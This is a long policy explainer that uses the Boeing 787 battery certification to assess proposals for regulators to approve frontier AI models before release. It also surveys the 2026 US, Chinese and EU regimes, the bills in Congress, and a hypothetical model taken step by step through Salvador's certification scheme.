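# Could AI models be approved before release the way aircraft designs are?

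## How an airliner design is approved, and what the AI version would be

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it, and a newly designed airliner cannot enter normal service without one. Since 2023 some legislators, AI companies and researchers have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models. The developer would have to show a regulator that a model is acceptably safe, and could release it only once the regulator agreed.

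This kind of regime is called approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as regulation that requires a minimum amount of experiment and makes a government licence depend, wholly or partly, on the results. New medicines are approved this way, and some of the writing on AI uses them as its starting point. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) starts mainly from aircraft instead and sets out a step-by-step approval process for AI models based on the FAA's.

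The Boeing 787 is a good case for studying the FAA's process because one part of that process went wrong and the failure is well documented. A 787's lithium-ion battery caught fire sixteen months after the FAA approved the design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the approval in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

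### From application to certificate

Boeing applied for the 787's type certificate on March 28, 2003. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases. The step after the opening paperwork is to settle the certification basis, a list, fixed for each project, of the requirements the aircraft must meet.

For an airliner, most of these requirements come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. Part 25 covers multi-engine aircraft with more than 19 seats or a takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds, according to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes*. Its requirements are very specific. Under section 25.803, the maker of an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats must show that a full load of passengers and crew can get out within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. Under section 25.631, the aircraft must be able to keep flying and land after its tail hits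 an 8-pound bird at design cruising speed.

The basis normally consists of the rules in force on the day of application. The 787 also had to meet later amendments, up to May 2009, because Boeing asked for more time, according to the FAA's *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014). (A separate changed-product rule decides which version a later modification must meet.)

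Part 25 already had rules for batteries, but they weren't written for large lithium-ion ones. When Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it meant to use such batteries on the 787, the agency concluded that the rules left out several ways they can fail. It addressed the gap with special conditions, which are rules for one aircraft model whose new features fall outside the existing regulations. The FAA made the battery conditions final in September 2007, with nine requirements. The second, as the NTSB later quoted it, was that the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The 787 needed special conditions on 13 other subjects, including unauthorised access to the aircraft's data networks. Aviation regulators can therefore approve technology that their existing rules don't cover, but in this case it took three years, even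 though makers of phones and electric cars had already encountered the hazard.

The next step is the certification plan, which pairs each requirement with a means of compliance, meaning the agreed test, analysis or inspection. The FAA approved the first plan for the 787's electrical system in December 2005.

The applicant then has to show the regulator that the design meets each requirement. Boeing and its suppliers produced the evidence, and FAA engineers, or Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act for it, decided whether it was sufficient. Only the FAA itself can issue the certificate. Some of the evidence comes from flight tests. Boeing (2026) counted nearly 1,000 test flights for the 737-10, even though that aircraft is only the newest member of an existing family. Much of the rest comes from analysis, as it did for the battery.

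Boeing had to estimate how often a battery cell would vent, meaning burst its seal and release gas. The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 similar industrial cells in service and knew of no failures among them. Boeing used that record to estimate roughly one venting in 10 million flight hours. Boeing also had to know how bad a short circuit inside a cell could get, so in November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a pre-production battery. Smoke came out, but the neighbouring cells only warmed up and did not vent. Boeing concluded that this kind of failure would stay inside one cell.

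The FAA issued the type certificate on August 26, 2011, more than eight years after the application.

### After the certificate

After approval, a second stage begins, called continued airworthiness. The manufacturer must report certain failures, and the FAA can issue airworthiness directives that require owners and operators to make changes to aircraft already flying.

On January 7, 2013, mechanics in Boston found a battery burning in a parked Japan Airlines 787. On January 16, a second battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The same day, the FAA issued an emergency directive, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013). It required operators to modify the battery system, or take other steps the FAA approved, "before further flight". This grounded the six 787s registered in the US, and authorities elsewhere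 grounded theirs. In April, the FAA accepted a redesign with a sealed steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke overboard, and the fleet could return to service.

The estimate was one venting in 10 million flight hours, but the 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total when the second battery failed. The NTSB traced the error to particular pieces of evidence. The failure rate came from batteries in industrial installations, and nobody had documented how conditions there compared with those in an aircraft. The nail test was done only once, on a battery that differed from the final design and was below its maximum operating temperature. When investigators repeated the test at that temperature, the failure spread to every cell. Boeing's safety assessment did not identify the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell, and neither Boeing's authorised staff nor the FAA's engineers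 caught the omission. The wording of the second special condition was also ambiguous, and Boeing and FAA witnesses testified that they had applied it only to failures that produced both smoke and fire.

The approval failed here, on the part of the aircraft that was new. The system around the approval limited the damage. The FAA could ground every US aircraft of the type within a day, and investigators could use the written record of requirements, plans and tests to find the weak point in the process. Nobody died. A joint FAA and Boeing team reviewed the rest of the aircraft, leaving the battery to the investigators, and judged that some design errors will always get through in a product this complex.

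### Design, factory, aircraft, airline

The type certificate covers the design and nothing else. An airliner needs three further approvals before it can carry passengers for an American airline:

- a production certificate, for the factory's ability to keep building aircraft that match the approved design;
- an airworthiness certificate, for each individual aircraft;
- an air carrier certificate, for the airline, including its crew training, maintenance and operating procedures.

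A design can keep its approval even when individual aircraft built to it are not approved for delivery. The 787 kept its type certificate throughout a period, starting in late 2020, when the FAA twice halted deliveries over production flaws, including unacceptable gaps between fuselage panels (Michigan Public, 2022). The FAA also stopped letting Boeing's own authorised staff issue airworthiness certificates, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It fully restored that right only from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

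Proposals for AI often combine these different kinds of approval. Salvador would have the regulator certify both the model and the data centres that train and store it, much as aviation regulators approve factories. But they inspect factories because any aircraft may differ slightly from the drawings, whereas copies of a computer file are identical. Salvador wants the data centres to protect against theft, which may well be worth requiring but is not what a production certificate does. Another common suggestion, licensing the developer as a company, is more like the airline's certificate than the approval of a design.

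### How much of the safety record belongs to certification

The aviation approach is appealing largely because of its safety record. Salvador counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count covers only passenger airlines; cargo crews died in crashes in the same period. It also predates January 29, 2025, when a regional jet flying for American Airlines and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The 64 deaths on the jet raised the passenger-airline count to 66, which is still remarkably low for something like 150 million flights.

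It is much less clear how much of this safety record is due to certification. The Washington collision raised questions mainly about a helicopter route that passed under an approach path and about how controllers and crews kept aircraft apart. It is not obvious that a better design approval of the jet would have prevented it. Nor is certification the only reason for the years without a crash, since air traffic control, pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also contributed. The tally also covers only American airlines, so it omits the 346 people killed in the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes of 2018 and 2019, which both involved the 737 MAX, a design that the FAA had certified.

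Certification probably deserves a good part of the credit, then, but we can't tell from the death count how much. A country that copied type certification for AI but left out the reporting, the investigators and the power to ground would have little reason to expect aviation's results.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it using software that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on vast amounts of text and other data. The weights determine how the model behaves. They amount to a single file, and Salvador points out that anyone who obtains it is in much the same position as the company that paid for the training.

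Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a helpful assistant. Other people can use it to change the model again, including in ways the developer tried to prevent.

Safeguards are the measures that limit harmful use. Some are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are external, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and rules on who gets access. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can leave off the external safeguards. So "approving the model" could mean approving the weights alone or the weights together with a particular set of external safeguards, and the two would require different tests. Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the main reasons approval fits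 AI badly.

### The rough mapping

Salvador argues that the stages of AI development already match those of aircraft development, from design through an expensive prototype to tests, release and monitoring. They do match in broad outline, but the comparison has problems in the details.

| In aviation | For a frontier model | Where the match is strained |
|---|---|---|
| Type design | The weights | Engineers specify an aircraft part by part. Training produces the weights, and nobody can yet reliably read off from them what the model will do. |
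| Prototype | The trained model before release | The trained model is already the finished product. Its developer can use it, and a thief can take it, before any approval. |
| Ground and flight tests | Evaluations of what the model can do and how it behaves | Flight tests cover a stated range of speeds, weights and conditions. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. |
| Grounding order | Order to withdraw or change the model | The order works on a model that runs on its developer's computers. It does not reach copies that people have downloaded. |

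One step would be easier for AI than for aircraft. It is easy to check that a copy of the weights matches the approved version, but a factory needs many inspectors to check that an aircraft matches its drawings.

Salvador's process would apply to any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Before training, the developer would need permission, which would require predicting the model's abilities at several points during training and showing that its security was adequate. The regulator and developer would draw up the certification basis during training. Tests would follow, and a successful developer would receive a document setting out the conditions of release and the safety measures to maintain afterwards.

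The timing of the certification basis would differ from aviation's. When Boeing applied in 2003, a thick body of rules already existed, and special conditions filled the gaps. A frontier model has no equivalent of Part 25, so nearly all of its certification basis would consist of what the FAA calls special conditions. The 787 battery shows what can go wrong with just one set of those. Carpenter and Ezell add that the harms from AI are highly uncertain, that the risks may spread from one place to another, and that several parties are involved with a model over its life. They conclude that a simple transfer would not work, though they expect better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the obstacles.

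### What does not count as approval

Several weaker or different rules are often grouped with approval. Disclosure requires a developer to give the public or the government information about a model. Registration requires the developer to tell an authority that the model exists. In an audit, an outsider examines the model or the company. Liability makes the developer pay if the model causes harm. Under any of these rules, the developer can release the model without anyone's permission. An audit becomes approval only if the law forbids release until the auditor is satisfied.

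The Boeing 787 suggests that a power to recall a product is not equivalent to a power to approve it, because the burden of proof falls on the regulator instead of the manufacturer. Salvador, by contrast, holds that a regulator who can force a product off the market is "an approval regulator in all but name", since it also has effective control over release. Before the 787 was certified, Boeing had to show that the battery met the requirements, and the FAA could withhold approval until it did. To ground the fleet afterwards, the FAA had to determine that an unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, which was easy after two batteries had burned. A regulator with only a recall power over AI would have to make the equivalent case against a model already in use, perhaps without evidence as clear as a fire.

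## What governments require before an AI model is released today

As of December 2026, no government approves frontier models the way the FAA approves airliners. China comes closest, requiring companies to get official clearance before they open a chatbot or similar service to the public. The European Union places duties on developers but lets them release models without prior approval. In the United States, no federal law requires developers to submit a model to anyone before release. Even so, the US government removed one leading model from public use in June 2026 and delayed the wide release of another for 12 days.

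| Regime | Subject of the examination | Examiner | Waiting period | Power to refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: testing agreements | Capabilities that bear on national security | A Commerce Department unit | None set by law | No |
| US: order of June 2026 | Hacking ability | Security agencies | Up to 30 days | Not in the order's text |
| China: filing | Mainly the content of a service's answers | The provider, then the internet regulator | Often several months | Yes |
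| EU: AI Act | Risks of the most capable models | The developer; the European Commission can check | None | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

### American testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with it in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, as the think tank CSIS noted in *Toward a Federal Framework*. CAISI assesses what a model can do and what that means for national security before the public gets access. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and other officials, but it has no power to stop the release.

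The public may not hear about the finding either. White House officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

That order followed a scare over hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. Some officials then talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of models reaching the public only after "they've been proven safe".

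The order that Donald Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does much less than that. It sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
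3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Every step the developer takes is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

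Even a developer that completed the whole process would not get a decision on whether its model was safe enough. The classified tests only determine whether a model is covered. The order sets no pass mark for release and no consequence if officials dislike what they find. It also deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model could raise serious concerns about biological weapons and still not count as covered. Boeing could read the nine conditions its battery had to meet, but the order's criteria are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

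The details were left to a framework that agencies finished by the August deadline. The White House planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on October 13, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). In a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the White House cyber office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, as Reed reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026).

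### Fable and GPT-5.6

The government's actions went well beyond the order's text and began before Trump signed it. Anthropic had shared a preview of Mythos with 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software, and it planned to add 70 more. The White House opposed the expansion, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

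On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time. The directive blocked access for anyone who was not a US citizen, according to CSIS. In practice it ended all public access to the models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can now suspend a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. The public can use Fable again, and Anthropic released version 5.2 in November.

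The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which the company had planned to open to everyone on June 26. OpenAI instead launched a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cited The Information. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI complied but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

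### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. It says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In the think tank's view, calling the framework voluntary means little, because every developer saw what happened to Fable.

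*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also argued on June 26 that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval regime.

The main counterargument is legal. Before the Fable restrictions, Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require a permit without a statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. That may well be right about a formal permit, but the administration didn't need one. It used export controls on Anthropic, and OpenAI then complied with a request.

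The Center's claim fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI wanted a wide release, the government asked it to wait, and OpenAI went ahead only after the government agreed. Fable is a weaker example because officials acted after the model was public, which was closer to grounding the 787 than to refusing it a certificate. Still, their action probably made OpenAI more willing to accept the government's request two weeks later. Both cases predate the August framework, so they can't show how it works.

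The US system also isn't approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, where the licence depends on test results. Outsiders don't know which tests GPT-5.6 had to pass, or whether test results affected the decision to allow its release. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which seems a better description. The government can hold a model back, but developers can't look up what they must show to get it released. This lack of published requirements is why the Center fears that a president could use the power to help friends and punish enemies.

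### Auditors by the end of the year

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted at the time that the accord raised questions about enforcement. It had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

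By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The pledges are voluntary, and no release has to wait for the result. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

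The binding rules in the United States come from the states. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and reduce severe risks. Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement. Illinois kept it in its law, S.B. 315, according to CSIS. None of the three laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

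### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would give the federal government legal power over AI model releases. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under all three bills a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

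| Bill | Sponsors | Testers | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

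MONITOR is the closest to a type certificate in one important way, because a developer could not release its model if the regulator did not respond. Under the other two bills, it seems, the government would have to step in to stop a release. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising what the administration already does. But under MONITOR, the power would come from Congress, and developers would know that they needed permission.

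SAFE AI covers the most. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release. That would cover the period when a developer can already use a finished model that nobody has approved. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would be enough to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

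The drawback of SAFE AI is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Eighteen months would be quick by aviation's standards, but Hashim and colleagues call it a very long wait for AI.

FRONTIER relies more on disclosure and audits. In the version Trahan promoted in *What They're Saying*, the largest developers would publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led that version but has not formally joined the revised one.

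None of the three is close to becoming law. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them, because any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help. But in the states, CSIS found that the strictest proposals had failed while less demanding ones passed. California's governor vetoed the best-known of the strict proposals, S.B. 1047, in 2024.

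### China's filing system

China has required companies to get clearance before releasing some AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The requirement applies to services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which officials interpret broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt. China therefore clears the service, whereas an AI version of an aircraft type certificate would cover the model itself.

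The provider first carries out a security assessment. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests. The national office then decides whether to accept the filing.

China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for the tests in 2024. They list 31 risks, from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The assessor asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 300 questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set of at least 300 questions that it should answer, which stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

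This looks more like a certification basis than anything the US government has published, because a provider knows the requirements, the tests and the pass marks before it applies. But the tests mostly check whether the authorities would accept the model's answers, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The tests would be a poor template for a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities, though they are evidence that a government can set numerical pass marks and hold companies to them.

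A company only has to register with the regulator's local office if it builds its service on a model someone else has already filed and connects to that model through the provider's interface. This saves work because the regulator doesn't have to examine the same model again for every product that uses it. At the end of 2024, the regulator counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones, and both lists have grown since.

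A service that needs a filing cannot lawfully open without one, the regulator can reject an application, and applicants have often waited several months, though the process is officially filing rather than licensing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the result as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may output. It warns that American vetting before release could become a similar veto.

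### Duties and recall powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models directly, whatever service they end up in. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. (A separate rule decides when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties.)

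The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Salvador's proposal. The Commission can designate smaller models too. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

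The developer does most of this examination itself, and the Act does not require an outside evaluator. Many developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Under the Code, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The Act does require a conformity assessment before high-risk AI systems, such as certain hiring tools, go on sale, but this rule does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

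The Commission enforces these duties after a model is released, and has had the power to do so since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

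The Commission bears the burden of proof, as with any recall power, but the developer must already have tested the model and documented the results. If the tests were poor or missing, the Commission can act on that failure without proving that the model is dangerous.

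## The case for approval on the aviation pattern

People who want regulators to approve AI models before release think a recall, which the European Commission has the power to order, may come too late. *Certified Safe* opens with an example from medicine. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a common treatment for throat infections as a liquid. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the last of it. The next year, Congress required drug companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

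The FDA could recall a drug by collecting the bottles, but recalling an AI model may be impossible. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of several cases in which an AI capability spread soon after release.

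They add that a developer may not know everything its model can do, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, and that safeguards can fail when people work hard to get round them. So a company could release a model without knowing it was dangerous, and find out when criminals already had copies. Running a trained model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it.

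This is a good argument for checking any model whose weights the developer means to publish. It is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off, as Fable's withdrawal in June 2026 showed. Approval at release also does not prevent the weights from being stolen earlier. That is why Anderljung and colleagues also consider a licence to develop a frontier model, and why Salvador would have the regulator step in before training starts.

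Approval would also put the burden of proof on developers, who know far more about their models than officials or the public do. Developers would need approval again for each new model. Salvador expects this to keep most of them honest, since rivals overtake a frontier model within about a year and a company in trouble with its regulator would soon fall behind. Boeing is a difficult case for this theory, because in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a fraud-conspiracy charge concerning the 737 MAX. Salvador attributes this to aircraft makers needing new approvals less often, which gives them less to lose.

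Another argument for approval is that competition gives developers a reason to rush safety tests. The developer that releases first collects the profit, while the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Salvador cites a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date. If every developer has to pass the same review, none gains by skipping tests. This only works among companies under the same regulator, so an American agency couldn't slow down a Chinese competitor.

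Salvador doubts that the right to sue would deal with the same problem at lower cost. Plaintiffs would usually have to prove negligence, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the model works. A company that did what the rest of the industry did would probably escape liability. And a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it could pay.

Finally, supporters think the work is manageable. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Salvador thinks an AI regulator could manage with fewer people, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model and a compute threshold would exempt all other models from review.

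### From the 2023 hearings to Amodei's essay

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that the United States needed a licensing regime for AI. The next month, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. He also wanted tests that models would have to pass before public release, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called for a review like the FDA's.

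Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, then worked out a more careful version. They listed air travel among the industries where companies need government permission for risky activities. They would require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. Aviation has a precedent for the development licence too, since American rules require a special certificate to test-fly an experimental aircraft.

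But Anderljung and colleagues thought it was too early to require licenses. They believed that licensing the models of 2023 might have burdened developers more than the risks justified, and that early rules could have locked in the wrong requirements. They first wanted better tests and a regulator with enough experts of its own that it wouldn't depend on the companies for information.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a legislative framework that began with a licensing regime run by an independent body (Inside Privacy, 2023). The body would have licensed developers, much as the FAA certifies airlines, on conditions that included testing before release and reporting harm. The framework never became law, but the general idea had public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% favoured a regulator that would approve certain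 AI systems in advance, and a later survey in which 70% did.

Anthropic came to the idea more slowly. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might become very dangerous but not what form the danger would take. A law written then might have demanded pointless work and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws such as California's S.B. 53.

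Amodei now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants governments to model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. He changed his mind because of Mythos, which he argues proved that these models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he thinks biological risks may soon follow. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test each model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. He adds that even this may not be enough for long, and he expects to want stricter rules if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

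Anderljung and colleagues said that licensing might be justified once models could cause severe harm, and Mythos is decent evidence that they now can, at least through hacking. Their other conditions are less clearly met. Anthropic (2026), in the regulatory framework it published with the essay, concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet.

In a footnote to his essay, Amodei warns, based on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules, that requirements which barely matter could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work while some of the biggest risks are left out. Certification could have the same problem. Writing a new certification basis for each project would help, but the regulator could still choose the wrong requirements.

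Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposal would exempt small developers, so it is not an obvious way to crush start-ups, but it could slow down a company growing fast enough to become a serious rival.

### One model through Salvador's process

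Amodei's essay discusses FAA-style regulation in a few paragraphs. *Certified Safe*, which Salvador wrote in 2024 as a Harvard undergraduate, sets out the whole procedure. The example below follows one model through it. The company, the model and its test scores are invented, but the steps are Salvador's.

Suppose a company called Northfield plans a general-purpose model called Heron. It wants to offer Heron to the public on a website and to sell businesses a service that lets them fine-tune their own versions.

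Northfield starts by talking informally with the regulator, which Salvador calls the Federal AI Administration. It then files a compute report. It expects to use 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^26, so Heron enters the process. The regulator could also include a model slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design. No known model had reached 10^26 when Salvador wrote, so he was designing the process for the next generation of models.

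Next, Northfield needs permission to train Heron. The regulator appoints a board of officials and outside experts, like the boards the FAA sets up for large projects. Northfield's application describes Heron's design, training data, training schedule and planned release. It also covers safety measures during training and data centre security.

In the most unusual part of the application, Northfield must predict what Heron will be able to do at several checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers routinely save during training. It can start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models that relate the computing power and data used in training to the model's average error. Predicting a particular skill from average error is harder, so each prediction has a tolerance range. Northfield predicts that Heron will complete 30% to 40% of a set of hacking exercises at the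 checkpoint a third of the way through training.

Northfield has reason to predict the model's ability accurately, because it will have to pay for security it doesn't need if it overestimates, and the board may pause training later if it underestimates. The board checks the reasoning, finds it sound and issues a training authorisation.

A third of the way through training, Heron completes 55% of the exercises. Northfield must revise its later predictions, even if it can't explain the surprise. The new forecast is well above the old one, so the board orders tighter security. The board could stop training in an extreme case, such as a model that already matched the best in the world at this point and was still improving quickly.

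Salvador invented the checkpoint predictions, and nothing in the FAA's process quite corresponds to them. They may be the most useful part of the scheme, because a regulator would learn about a surprising model months before release, in time to protect it from thieves. Salvador recommends them even for governments that don't adopt approval. But they cover only the skills that somebody thought to test, and some skills seem to appear abruptly as models grow, though researchers dispute how often this happens.

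While Heron trains, the regulator and Northfield write the certification basis and the certification plan. Aircraft makers similarly save time by planning their tests while they build prototypes. Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, and the requirements together to cover every serious way the model could cause harm. He doesn't list them, and he thinks the list would be longer than his 60-page report.

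The planned release affects what goes into the basis. A model for Northfield's own staff, for example, might face fewer requirements about bias than one for the public. What the regulator learns during the model's training might also affect the basis. Tests on the checkpoints show that Heron can use websites without help, so the regulator adds a special condition. Heron must reliably obey the files on websites that list which pages automated visitors should leave alone.

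After training, Northfield has to show that Heron meets the requirements. It runs the agreed tests and tries to bring out Heron's worst behaviour, using the methods that real users will have. Because customers will be able to fine-tune Heron, the testers fine-tune it too. For requirements too broad for a single test, Northfield writes a structured argument, called a safety case, that divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. Engineers already write safety cases for submarines and railways.

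The regulator then has to find that Heron complies. It gets full access to the model, including the weights, so it can repeat anything Northfield did. It reruns a sample of the tests without telling Northfield in advance which ones, and adds tests that no developer has seen. Similarly, the FAA's own pilots fly a new aircraft to check the manufacturer's data.

Heron fails one requirement because, after some cheap fine-tuning, it answers dangerous questions about pathogens that it normally refuses. Northfield can offer more evidence, change the model or change the release. Changing the model would mean repeating a large share of the finished tests, so Northfield drops the fine-tuning service from the release and keeps the website, and the board accepts the change.

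Under Salvador's scheme, the regulator approves a set of weights for a stated kind of release with stated safeguards, so a model that is legal to offer on a website could still be illegal to offer as a download.

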